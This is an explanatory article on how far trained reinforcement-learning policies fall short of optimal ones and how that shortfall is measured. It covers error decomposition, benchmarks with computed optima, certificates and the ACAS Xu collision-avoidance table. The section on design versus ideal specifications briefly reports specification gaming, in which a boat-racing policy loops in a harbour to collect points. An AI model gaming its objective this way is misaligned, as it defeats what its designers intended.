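# How close trained policies come to the optimal policy, and how that is measured

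## What it means for a trained policy to fall short of the best one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to make a series of decisions. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every situation. In the standard mathematical setting, a best possible policy, called the optimal policy, always exists. Training aims to find it but usually produces a worse one. The optimality gap is the difference in expected reward between the optimal policy and the trained one. For most trained systems, nobody knows how large the gap is, because measuring it directly requires the optimal policy, and people usually train a policy because they don't have the optimal one.

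### States, actions, rewards and return

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines using five parts. A state describes the current situation, such as the position of a self-driving car or the health of a patient. An action is an option available to the decision-maker in that state. Transition probabilities give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number, here between 0 and 1, to each state-action pair. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

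The return of a policy is the total reward it collects, with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as a reward now. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which Chen and colleagues call the effective horizon. Here the effective horizon is 100, so a policy that earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step has a return of 100.

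The value of a policy π in a state s, written Vπ(s), is its expected return from that state. The Q-value Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1959 theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus that a single policy has the highest possible value from every starting state. Such a policy is called optimal, and V⋆ and Q⋆ are its value and Q-values. Taking the action with the highest Q⋆ in each state gives an optimal policy.

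The entries of that table satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average, over possible next states, of the highest Q⋆ there)

This gives a way to compute the optimum, called value iteration. It starts with any table and repeatedly replaces every entry with the right-hand side of the equation. Each round multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ. If the initial entries are wrong by up to 100 and γ = 0.99, about 690 rounds bring every entry within 0.1 of the true value. Value iteration requires the transition probabilities and a table small enough to update in full. It is therefore impractical for chess, where the rules are known but there are far too many positions, and for a hospital that has only records and not the transition probabilities.

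### From the intention to the policy in use

Value iteration finds a policy that is optimal for the reward function it is given, but that function may not capture what the person who wrote it wanted. In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished between the ideal, design and revealed specifications of a task. (Alexander (2018), in the mailing-list message *AI and safety*, credits DeepMind's safety blog for the terms "ideal" and "revealed".) Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate all three with a robot that has to move a mug.

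The ideal specification is what the designers want, which here is for the robot to move the mug to its new place within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is the objective they give the training procedure. For the mug, it might be a formula that adds points for keeping away from other objects and deducts points for slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is how the finished robot behaves.

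A policy can fall short at either link of this chain. Between the design specification and the revealed one, training may fail to find the policy that scores best on the stated objective. This loss is the optimality gap, which is measured only against that objective. Between the ideal specification and the design specification, the stated objective may be wrong, and then even a perfect optimiser produces the wrong behaviour. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Rudner and Toner give the example of a boat-racing video game in which a policy trained on points learned to loop endlessly in a harbour instead of finishing the race. Longer training would not have fixed this, because looping earned the points.

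Rudner and Toner give several reasons why the design specification is hard to get right, including situations the designers did not foresee and goals that cannot be written as a simple equation. In some systems the stated objective is itself learned, as with the reward models that developers fit to human preferences and then use to train language models.

### Approximation, estimation and optimisation

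The loss under a fixed objective has several sources, which need different remedies. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, splits this loss into three parts. The paper covers supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict outputs from labelled examples, but the same split applies to decisions.

A commuter's choice of road is small enough to work out in full. Mornings are dry 70% of the time and wet 30% of the time, and each choice has a known worth:

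| | Dry morning | Wet morning |
|---|---|---|
| Short road | 10 | 2 |
| Long road | 7 | 8 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The optimal policy takes the short road when it is dry and the long road when it is wet. Its average reward is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 per morning.

Suppose the policy cannot observe the weather, so it must follow the same rule every day. The best such rule is always to take the short road, which is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. This is 1.8 less than the optimal policy is worth, and the gap is approximation error, the loss that remains because no policy the model can represent is optimal. Training for longer or on more mornings does not reduce this error, but letting the policy observe the weather would remove it.

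Training also has to work from a sample. Suppose 40% of the mornings in the sample happened to be wet. The short road then averages 6.8 and the long road 7.4, so the procedure selects the long road. In the real climate, the long road is worth 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.3, which is 0.3 less than the short road. That 0.3 is estimation error, the loss from learning from limited data instead of the true environment.

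Finally, the procedure may stop before it has found the best rule for its own sample. If it stops at a policy that still stays at home on 20% of mornings and takes the long road on the rest, the policy earns 0.8 × 7.3 = 5.84. The further loss of 1.46 is optimisation error. The three errors, 1.8, 0.3 and 1.46, add up to the whole gap of 9.4 − 5.84 = 3.56, because each is the difference in earnings between one policy and the next, starting from the optimum.

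Bottou and Bousquet define estimation error as an average over all possible samples, whereas the 0.3 above comes from a single unlucky sample. The long road looks better whenever more than a third of the sampled mornings are wet. This happens in about 35% of samples of ten mornings, 22% of samples of a hundred, and 1% of samples of a thousand. The average estimation error therefore falls from roughly 0.1 with ten mornings to almost zero with a thousand.

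Rosenberg (2018) points out in lecture slides that optimisation error can be negative. Stopping early always lowers performance on the training sample, but it may raise performance on the true distribution. Suppose the procedure stops when the policy still takes the short road on 20% of mornings. On the sample this policy averages 7.28, worse than the 7.4 of always taking the long road. In the real climate it averages 7.36, slightly better than the 7.3 of always taking the long road, because the policy that scores best on the sample is not the best one in the real climate, and the procedure stopped before fully reaching it.

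Reducing one of the three errors can also increase another. A larger family of possible policies lowers approximation error but usually raises estimation error, because more policies can fit chance patterns in the sample. More data lowers estimation error but takes longer to process. Bottou and Bousquet therefore distinguish problems limited by data from those limited by computing time. If data is the limit, there is time to optimise until optimisation error is negligible. If computing time is the limit, optimising roughly over more examples can work better than optimising carefully over fewer. In their analysis, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model on one random example at a time, was among the best methods at producing a good final predictor despite being among the worst at optimising. A policy may therefore be far from optimal even after training has fully converged, and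 stopping before convergence may be a sensible use of limited computing time.

### Why specification error is a separate term

Specification error can't be added to the other three numbers because it is measured on a different scale. Suppose the short road in the example runs past a school. If asked, the designers would have taken 4 points off every drive along it, but the stated objective omits this penalty. By the intended scoring, the short road is worth 6 on dry mornings and −2 on wet ones, so the best policy is to take the long road every day, for an average of 7.3. The optimal policy under the stated objective still takes the short road when it is dry, and by the intended scoring it earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6. The specification error is the difference between the two averages, 0.7.

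Under the intended scoring, the best policy is always to take the long road, which is the rule the unlucky sample selected. A larger and more accurate sample would have led the procedure to choose the short road every morning, which is worth only 3.6 by the intended scoring, 3.7 points less than the long road. Even the half-trained policy that sometimes stays at home scores higher than 3.6, despite its gap of 3.56 under the stated objective. A smaller optimality gap under the stated objective indicates better performance on the intended goal only to the extent that the two objectives agree on the policies being compared.

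### When the policy gathers its own data

The commuter's choice of road doesn't affect tomorrow's weather, but in most reinforcement learning problems the action helps determine the next state, so the policy determines which situations the training data contains. Long and Han (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, adopt the categories of approximation, estimation and optimisation error from supervised learning, and identify distribution mismatch as the main reason estimation is harder in reinforcement learning. Data from one policy covers the states that policy reaches, and the policy one wants may mostly visit different states.

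How serious this is depends on the learner's access to the environment. Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. If the learner can query a simulator at any state and action, the problem of coverage disappears. In online learning, the data comes only from the learner's own actions, so the learner has to balance trying unfamiliar actions against using those that already look good. In offline learning, the learner has a fixed set of records from someone else's policy and can't run further trials. More data of the same kind may then be useless, just as a million records of a commuter who always takes the short road contain nothing about the long road on wet mornings.

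Even with good coverage, learning a near-optimal policy takes many samples. For problems small enough to fit in a table, Long and Han put the number needed to get within ε of the optimum on the order of H³ × S × A / ε², where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With ten steps, a thousand states, four actions and ε = 0.1, that is 400 million samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The formula is no longer useful when the states are, say, camera images, because there are too many possible images. Practitioners therefore use neural networks and other approximations, which introduce approximation error.

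Poor coverage can also make training appear to have converged when the policy is still far from optimal. For example, suppose a corridor has twenty doors, each with a left and a right handle, where a wrong choice ends the run and only the far end holds a reward of 1. A policy that picks handles at random gets through about once in a million runs, so its optimality gap is almost the whole reward. Yet correcting the choice at any single door only raises the success rate to two in a million. The gradient of the return is therefore close to zero, and a training method that follows it barely changes the policy. Agarwal and colleagues use a similar chain of states as their example of vanishing gradients. They also prove that methods of this type unavoidably depend on coverage even when the gradients are exact, so noise in the data is not the only problem.

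Their measure of coverage is the distribution mismatch coefficient, D. For each state, take the share of time that the optimal policy spends there (with later visits discounted) and divide it by the share of training runs that start there. D is the largest of these ratios. If the optimal policy spends 10% of its time in a state where one training run in 10,000 begins, D is at least 1,000. For a method called natural policy gradient, which climbs the slope of the return with a correction for how strongly each parameter affects the policy, Agarwal and colleagues bound the gap after T rounds of training. Leaving out constants, and for two actions, the bound is

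gap ≤ √[ (κ × estimation error + D × approximation error) / (1−γ)³ ] + 1 / ((1−γ)√T)

where κ is another coverage factor, and both errors are average squared errors in fitting the values. The three sources of loss from supervised learning are all here, with optimisation error as the last term. What has changed is the multipliers. At γ = 0.99 the expression under the root is a million times the fitting errors. To push the bound down to a gap of 1, out of a possible return of 100, the weighted fitting errors must be well below one in a million and T well above 10,000. This is an upper limit and real gaps may be far smaller, but it shows why a low error on the training data is weak evidence of a small gap.

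### The gap as a sum of single mistakes

An exact formula relates the gap to the losses of individual actions. The loss of an action a in state s is V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a), the value given up by taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. It is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other.

Now let the trained policy run from a state s₀, and write s₁, s₂ and so on for the states it reaches. By the definition of Q⋆, the expected loss at step t is the average of

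V⋆(sₜ) − rₜ − γV⋆(sₜ₊₁)

Multiply the loss at each step by its discount γᵗ and add up all the steps. The term −γV⋆(s₁) from step 0 cancels the term +γV⋆(s₁) from step 1, the next pair cancels in the same way, and so on without end. What survives is V⋆(s₀) minus the discounted sum of the rewards, and the expected value of that sum is just the trained policy's own value. So the discounted losses add up exactly to the optimality gap. Since the discounts themselves add up to 1/(1−γ), the result has a second form:

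gap = 1/(1−γ) × (average loss per action, over the states that the trained policy visits)

The average weights each state by its discounted share of visits. The identity is the case of the performance difference lemma in which one policy is optimal. The lemma itself compares any two policies in this way, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute it to Kakade and Langford (2002).

The lemma also works in the other direction. The gap equals 1/(1−γ) times the average advantage of the optimal policy's actions, calculated from the trained policy's Q-values, over the states the optimal policy visits. Someone who has Q⋆, for instance from a solved game, can run the trained policy, look up the loss of each action and average the losses. If they have only the trained policy's Q-values, they also need to know which states the optimal policy visits, and they usually don't. In the corridor of doors, the policy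 looks unimprovable from the states it reaches because the improvement lies behind doors it almost never gets to.

### How far a small error in the Q-values can spread

Many training methods produce an estimate of Q⋆ and then act greedily, taking whichever action has the highest estimate. Suppose that every estimate is within ε of the truth. In some state the greedy action may be the wrong one, but only if its estimate was at least as high as the estimate for the best action. At worst the procedure overrated the chosen action by ε and underrated the best one by ε, so the true difference between them is at most 2ε. Every action of the greedy policy therefore has a loss of at most 2ε, and the identity above gives

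gap ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)

No better general bound is possible, as an example with one state and two actions shows. One action gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0.8, with γ = 0.99. Always taking the better action returns 100. The true Q-values are 100 for the better action and 0.8 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.8 for the worse one. With ε = 0.1, both estimates can be 99.9. If the greedy policy breaks this tie in favor of the worse action, it does so at every step and returns 80. Errors of about 0.1% in the Q-values then reduce the return by 20%. The gap of 20 equals the bound, 2 × 0.1/0.01.

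That example requires errors in opposite directions, in the same state, on every step, and ordinary errors seldom line up that way. If the best action in every state beats the runner-up by more than 2ε, the greedy policy always picks the best action and its gap is zero, even if the estimated values are off by as much as ε. *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2020) calls the smallest such margin over all states the "optimality gap". That usage is common in this literature, but "action gap" is less confusing, because the margin is a property of the problem and does not depend on any trained policy.

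The bound assumes accurate estimates but doesn't address how to learn them. Du and colleagues study problems in which the state and action determine the next state, and some linear function of d given features is close to Q⋆ everywhere. When the approximation error is small compared with the action gap divided by √d, their algorithm finds the optimal policy in a number of trial runs roughly proportional to d. When the error is somewhat larger, they show that on some problems every algorithm needs exponentially many runs to find even a reasonably good policy, although a good approximation exists. Errors can also compound during learning. For the classical methods that refit the values in rounds, Agarwal and colleagues list a bound on the gap of ε/(1−γ)², up to constants, where ε is now the largest fitting error in any round. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 1,000, which rules out no policy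 in a problem where returns cannot exceed 100.

A related bound covers errors in the reward itself. Chen and colleagues show that if two reward functions differ by at most η in every state and action, then the value of any policy differs between them by at most η/(1−γ), and so does the optimal value. Applying this bound twice shows that a policy that is optimal for the stated rewards falls short of the intended optimum by at most 2η/(1−γ). The one-state example attains this limit as well. If the intended rewards are 1 and 0.8 but the designers write down 0.9 for both, an optimal policy for the stated rewards may always choose the worse action and lose 0.2 at every step. A slight misstatement of the reward can therefore do as much damage as a slight error in the Q-values. It is also harder to detect, because an engineer can test Q-values against the rewards the policy collects, but those rewards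 contain the misstatement.

### Return, agreement and the worst case

Researchers who say that a policy is close to optimal may have measured its shortfall in expected return, its agreement with an optimal policy (the share of states in which both take the same action), or its worst-case behaviour (the largest loss in any state that might come up). The shortfall in return depends on how much return each mistake loses and how often the policy reaches the state where it makes that mistake. Agreement doesn't account for the size of the loss, and worst-case behaviour doesn't account for how often it occurs, so a policy can do very well on one measure and very badly on another.

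Suppose 100 states form a circle, each step in either direction earns a reward of 1, and γ = 0.99. A policy that always goes anticlockwise has no optimality gap, yet it disagrees in every state with the optimal policy that always goes clockwise. Disagreements in states that the policy never reaches don't lower its return either. Low agreement with one particular optimal policy is therefore weak evidence that a policy is bad, unless the comparison counts every equally good action as correct.

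Suppose one of the hundred states in the circle has an exit to a place with no rewards and no way back, and the trained policy takes it. The policy acts optimally in the other 99 states. From a random starting point, it still loses on average about 63 of the 100 points that the optimal policy would earn, because it eventually reaches the exit wherever it starts. Developers often train a policy by imitation and score it on how often it picks the right action, but both this policy and an excellent one could score 99%.

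Average return barely reflects rare failures. If the bad exit lies in a state that comes up in one run out of a million, and taking it loses the policy 100 points, the expected shortfall is 0.0001 points, far too small for ordinary testing to detect. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the points stand for. It doesn't matter in a video game, but for an aircraft, engineers want a guarantee that covers every state. Averages can't provide one, so engineers use methods such as formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for all inputs in a given range.

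Return and average agreement also depend on the mix of situations in which they are measured. The commuter who always takes the short road has a gap of 1.8 when 30% of mornings are wet. If 60% are wet, the optimal policy earns 8.8 and the short road earns 5.2, so the gap doubles to 3.6, even though the commuter's policy and the value of each road on a wet or dry morning are unchanged.

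## Video-game benchmarks whose optimal policies have been computed

Value iteration can find an optimal policy for any problem whose table of states fits in a computer's memory, but researchers seldom have such a table for the games on which they train neural networks. For many popular games, even the number of states was unknown. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) built complete tables for 155 benchmark problems. Their dataset, BRIDGE, covers 67 Atari games, 55 levels of Procgen (a collection of computer-generated game levels) and 33 MiniGrid problems, in which a character moves around a small grid. Anyone can compare a trained policy's return on these problems with the exact optimum.

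### Enumerating the states

The program that built the tables recorded the reward and the next state for every action in every state. The tables range from tens of states to tens of millions, with 3 to 18 actions. Finding the optimum takes a single pass backwards through time. At the last step, the best action is the one with the highest reward. At each earlier step, it is the one that maximizes its reward plus the best total available from the next state.

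Laidlaw and colleagues cut some of the games short to keep the tables manageable. Episodes last between 10 and 200 steps, and the Atari game Freeway stops after 50. "Optimal" here means the highest score by the cut-off, so a policy that is optimal over 50 steps could still be a poor way to begin a full game. The problems are also deterministic, meaning that each one always starts in the same state and an action in a given state always has the same result. Many standard benchmarks are nearly deterministic too. In the usual Atari tests, for example, only the choice among 30 starting states is random.

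### How often training found the optimum

The main algorithm in the comparison was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which plays with its current policy and then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely. It keeps each update small so the new policy stays close to the one that gathered the data. Within 5 million steps, PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 problems. A deep Q-network (DQN), which trains a neural network to estimate Q-values and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, found one in 117.

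A policy passes only if it reaches the optimal return exactly, so PPO's 60 failures may include policies that missed by a single point as well as policies that never scored.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that the successes followed an odd pattern. They took the policy that picks every action at random, computed its exact Q-values from the tables, and asked what would happen if a player always took the action with the highest one. In 104 of the 155 problems, this was already optimal. PPO's results differed sharply between these problems and the rest:

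| Is acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (104 problems) | 80 | 24 |
| No (51 problems) | 15 | 36 |

That is a success rate of 77% in one group and 29% in the other.

The greedy rule can choose the wrong action. Suppose the left door gives a reward of 0.6, and the right door leads to two handles worth 1 and 0. A random player who goes right earns 0.5 on average, so the random policy's Q-values favour the left door, although a player who knows which handle to pull should go right. Looking one step further ahead fixes the mistake, because the right door is then valued at 1, the value of its best handle, instead of the average of the two.

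### Why the network is probably not the bottleneck

These problems are deterministic, so a fixed list of at most 200 actions solves each of them. A neural network of ordinary size should be able to represent such a list, so approximation error is unlikely to explain many of the failures. The returns also contain no noise that could mislead the learner, since the same actions always give the same return. Training may still never try the good sequence, which is a failure of exploration, or it may try the sequence but not update the policy to repeat it, which is a failure of optimisation.

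DQN's results support this. Between them, PPO and DQN solved 119 problems, so DQN must have solved 24 of the 60 that PPO failed, with the same budget of 5 million steps. In at least those 24 problems, the budget was sufficient and PPO used it inefficiently.

The argument fails when two states look identical on the screen but require different actions. A network chooses its action from what is on the screen, so no network, however large, can follow the list in both states. This might explain some of the failures, but it would not obviously produce the split in the table, which depends on what random play reveals about the game.

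### GORP and the effective horizon

To explain the pattern, Laidlaw and colleagues designed an algorithm simple enough to analyse, called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It settles on one action at a time:

1. From the current step, list every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. Play each sequence m times, finishing each episode with random actions.
3. Average the returns for each sequence, and find the sequence with the highest average.
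4. Fix the first action of that sequence permanently, move on one step, and start again.

With A actions there are Aᵏ sequences to try at each step. Each takes m episodes of T steps, and GORP repeats the procedure T times, so the total cost is T² × Aᵏ × m steps. This can also be written as T² × A^H, where

H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It is unrelated to the 1/(1−γ) that Chen and colleagues also call the effective horizon. In the worst case, a learner has to try nearly every sequence of T actions, so the number of tries grows as A^T. When H is much smaller than T, random exploration can be enough.

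The corridor of twenty doors from the previous section can have a very high or very low H, depending on its rewards. When the only reward is at the far end, random play succeeds only once in 524,288 attempts, even after the correct first handle. The random policy's exact Q-values favour the correct handle at every door, but estimating them takes hundreds of thousands of episodes. H is close to 20, and GORP needs hundreds of millions of steps. If every correct handle gave a reward of 1 instead, one episode per handle would be enough to identify the correct one. H would be 1, and the whole corridor would take at most 800 steps. Giving all those rewards at the end of the run would make no difference, because GORP always plays to the end. The greedy rule can therefore be optimal but take too many steps to learn in practice, which may explain some of the 24 problems in which it was optimal and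 PPO failed.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that the effective horizon, H, is at most 10.2 for Freeway, which has three actions and lasts 50 steps. The worst-case formula gives a bound of about 10²⁵ training steps, while the bound based on H is about 180 million. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so even the bound based on H is more than a hundred times too high.

Across the dataset, the effective horizon predicted PPO's performance better than earlier theory did. In the table below, the rank correlation and typical error cover the problems PPO solved, and the last column shows how often each measure correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed.

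| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with the steps PPO needed | Typical error | Correct on success or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of possible action sequences | 0.24 | 72 billion times | 63% |
| Episodes random play needs to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 6.3 million times | 72% |
| How many steps ahead rewards matter | 0.69 | 110,000 times | 75% |
| Number of states and actions | 0.26 | 20 times | 67% |
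| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 times | 86% |
| DQN's measured performance | 0.77 | 2.3 times | 85% |

Always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time, so 86% is a real improvement. However, the figures in the last column somewhat overstate the accuracy of every measure, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each cut-off between success and failure to fit these same problems. The effective horizon's advantage over the older measures also nearly disappears for DQN, where it is right 86% of the time, compared with 85% for two of the older measures and 75% for always predicting success.

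"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" also tests whether the effective horizon predicts the effect of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning without changing the optimal policy. On 77 modified MiniGrid problems, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the older measure based on how far ahead rewards matter had a higher correlation, 0.70.

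The effective horizon is more useful as an explanation than as a practical test, because computing it requires the full table, which is already enough to compute the optimal policy directly. It also does not account for generalisation, the ability to apply what works in one state to similar states.

### Adding randomness

Generalisation matters more when the same actions can lead to different states. In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues took the same 155 problems and added a 25% chance at every step that the game repeats the previous action. They could still compute the exact optimal return from the tables, but a fixed list of actions no longer solves most of the problems. GORP, which learns such a list, solved only 26.

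Their replacement, SQIRL, also explores at random, but it trains a neural network to predict the return of random play from any state and action. It then improves these predictions with up to four rounds of approximate value iteration and acts greedily on the result. SQIRL solved 69 problems, DQN 76 and PPO 96. SQIRL solved 85% of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. Acting greedily on the random policy's exact Q-values still achieved at least 95% of the optimal return in more than half of the problems. This suggests that the original pattern was not just a by-product of determinism.

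PPO's 96 here is not equivalent to its earlier 95. In the follow-up, a problem counted as solved if the algorithm's average return over 100 test episodes reached the optimum, and this test was run every 10,000 steps, up to 500 times per run. Because outcomes are random, a slightly suboptimal policy can pass one of those tests by luck. Failures are also harder to interpret, because the network now has to respond correctly to states that may never have appeared in training, and an error there could come from limited data or from the network itself.

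### Building a problem around its solution

A full-length Atari game has too many states to enumerate, so Laidlaw and colleagues could only compare algorithms with one another on these games. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) objects that such rankings can't show whether the best algorithm is close to optimal or all of them are poor. It proposes choosing a policy and value function first, then constructing a problem for which they are optimal.

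The proof of optimality uses the Bellman equation, written for costs instead of rewards. For each action, the experimenters add the immediate cost to the discounted value of the next state, then subtract the value of the current state. If the result is zero for the chosen policy's action and never negative for any other, the policy is optimal. The learner trains on the finished problem without access to the optimal policy, and the experimenters then measure directly how far it falls short of that policy. They have built problems of this kind that resemble robot arms, vehicles and quadrotors.

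A simulator moves in small time steps, while the equations of motion are continuous, so a policy that is optimal for the equations may not be exactly optimal in the simulator. When they want to measure how far a trained policy is from optimal, Ouerdane and colleagues therefore define the problem in discrete steps from the start. The method measures exactly how well an algorithm does on problems built this way, but it doesn't help measure how good a policy is for an existing problem, such as controlling a warehouse robot.

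### Bellman error

When a problem can't be enumerated or designed to have a known optimal policy, one obvious check is whether the learned Q-values are consistent with one another. The Q-value of an action should equal its reward plus the discounted Q-value of the policy's next action. The difference is the Bellman error, which an engineer can estimate from recorded data without knowing the optimal policy. If the error is zero for every state and action, the learned Q-values are exactly right for that policy.

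A small Bellman error is weak evidence that the learned Q-values are accurate. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) compares it with the value error, the difference between the learned Q-values and the policy's true ones. Suppose γ = 0.99 and every estimate is too high by exactly 1. Both sides of the Bellman equation are then too high, so most of the error cancels and the Bellman error is only 0.01. If the estimates are instead too high or too low by 1 at random, the value error is the same size, but the average Bellman error is about 1. At this γ, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

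Missing data makes this worse. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, neither gives any reward, and the data include only the step from state 1. The true value of both states is zero, but a network could assign 99 to state 1 and 100 to state 2, and the Bellman error on the recorded step would be 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0.

Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in deep networks trained on five simulated robot tasks. One method trained the network to minimise the Bellman error directly. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly trained the network towards targets computed from an earlier copy of itself. On the humanoid task with the noisiest data, the mean squared Bellman error was 0.07 for the direct method and 484 for fitted Q-evaluation. But the direct method's values were off by 63% of the average true value, compared with 10% for fitted Q-evaluation, so choosing the network with the lower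 Bellman error would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

The measure has some use, because the two errors were strongly correlated when the data came from the policy under evaluation and the comparison stayed within one training method. But even a perfect estimate of a policy's value shows only how much reward that policy gets, not how much more another policy could get.

### Differences between random seeds

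Another common check is to repeat training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training. Ju and Lan (2024), in *Strongly-polynomial time and validation analysis of policy gradient methods*, note that researchers often use only 3 or 5 seeds, because a single run can take millions of steps. If each run has a one-in-five chance of ending badly, there will be no bad runs about a third of the time with five seeds, and about half the time with three.

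The spread between seeds gives a lower bound on the worst run's gap to the optimal policy. The optimal policy earns at least as much as the best run, so if one run returns 80 and another 60, the worse policy has a gap of at least 20, apart from noise in measuring the returns. Agreement between seeds doesn't give an upper bound. In the corridor with a single reward at the end, nearly every run would return zero, so the seeds would agree almost perfectly even though the optimal policy would collect the reward.

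### Policy certificates

An upper bound on the gap between a policy's return and the optimal return requires an upper bound on the optimal return. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that computes one during learning by keeping track of all versions of the environment that are reasonably consistent with the data so far. The most favourable version gives an upper bound on the optimal return, and the least favourable gives a lower bound on the current policy's return. If the optimal return is at most 9.6 and the current policy's return is at least 9.1, the gap is at most 0.5. The algorithm outputs this bound on the gap before each episode, and with high probability all of the bounds it outputs are correct.

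*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests using such certificates to decide when to deploy a policy, by waiting until the certified gap falls below a chosen tolerance. The wait could be very long. Dann and colleagues prove a bound on the number of episodes needed that is proportional, ignoring logarithmic factors, to

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H here the length of an episode and ε the tolerance. For a thousand states, four actions, ten steps and a tolerance of 0.1, the first term is 40 million episodes and the second is 40 billion. This is a worst case, but it is also a tiny problem by the standards of video games.

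A policy may be optimal long before anyone can prove it. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) studies problems in which the aim is to maximize the probability of reaching a target state, and tests an algorithm that maintains upper and lower bounds on that probability. The algorithm typically settled on optimal policies by its second stage, while the bounds were still far apart. A large gap between the bounds may therefore reflect only a lack of data.

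The certificates of Dann and colleagues apply to problems whose states and actions can be listed in a finite table, including a version in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on background information such as a patient's history. They don't cover a neural network that learns from images. When *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommended certificates in 2026, it still cited the result for tables on how to compute them efficiently.

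### The advantage gap function

Ju and Lan propose a check that starts from the policy's own Q-values. In each state, it asks how much the policy could gain by changing its action once and then carrying on as before:

g(s) = (highest Qπ(s, a) over all actions) − Vπ(s)

They call this the advantage gap function, and prove that it limits the optimality gap from both sides:

g(s) ≤ V⋆(s) − Vπ(s) ≤ (largest g in any state) / (1−γ)

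The lower limit holds because the optimal policy must do at least as well as a policy that makes this one change. The upper limit comes from the performance difference lemma, because the average advantage of the optimal policy's actions can't exceed the largest g over all states. For example, when γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return can be at most 100. If no single change gains more than 0.01 in any state, the policy is within 1 point of optimal from every starting state.

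The guarantee depends on checking every state. For the policy that picks handles at random in the corridor, g is almost zero at the first door. At the last door, switching to the correct handle raises the chance of reaching the reward from a half to one, so g is 0.5. The check easily detects the bad policy if someone evaluates the last door, but the policy almost never reaches it. An engineer could evaluate that door with a simulator that can start in any state, but probably not with only the policy's own experience.

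In practice, the Q-values are also estimates. Ju and Lan prove that their estimate of the advantage gap becomes accurate as samples accumulate, if the states and actions are finite and the errors in the Q-values have limited bias and variance. One version of their method reuses the training data but certifies only the average performance of all the policies produced during training, so certifying the final policy requires new samples.

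For deep networks, the condition on the Q-values is the difficult one, because the Bellman error can't confirm it. If every Q-value is too high by 100, the errors cancel, because g depends only on differences between values in the same state. But underestimating the value of one good action in one important state can make a poor policy appear optimal. Ju and Lan acknowledge that with continuous actions, such as the torques of a robot's motors, even finding the best single change may be intractable.

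## ACAS Xu: neural networks that copy an optimal collision-avoidance table

Engineers working on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, first computed an optimal policy and then trained neural networks to copy it, because its table was too large for the onboard computers. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan also computed optimal policies, but used them to judge networks that had learned to play games without them. Anyone who has the ACAS Xu table can count the states in which a network's output differs from the table's.

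### From one table to 45 networks

The horizontal part of ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories every second: a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft need not manoeuvre. The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time τ until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

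The engineers modelled these encounters as a Markov decision process that assigns a large cost to collisions and a small cost to unnecessary alerts. They divided each quantity into steps and solved the model by dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration. The resulting table gives the expected cost of every advisory in every state. These costs are Q-values with the sign reversed, so the best advisory has the lowest cost.

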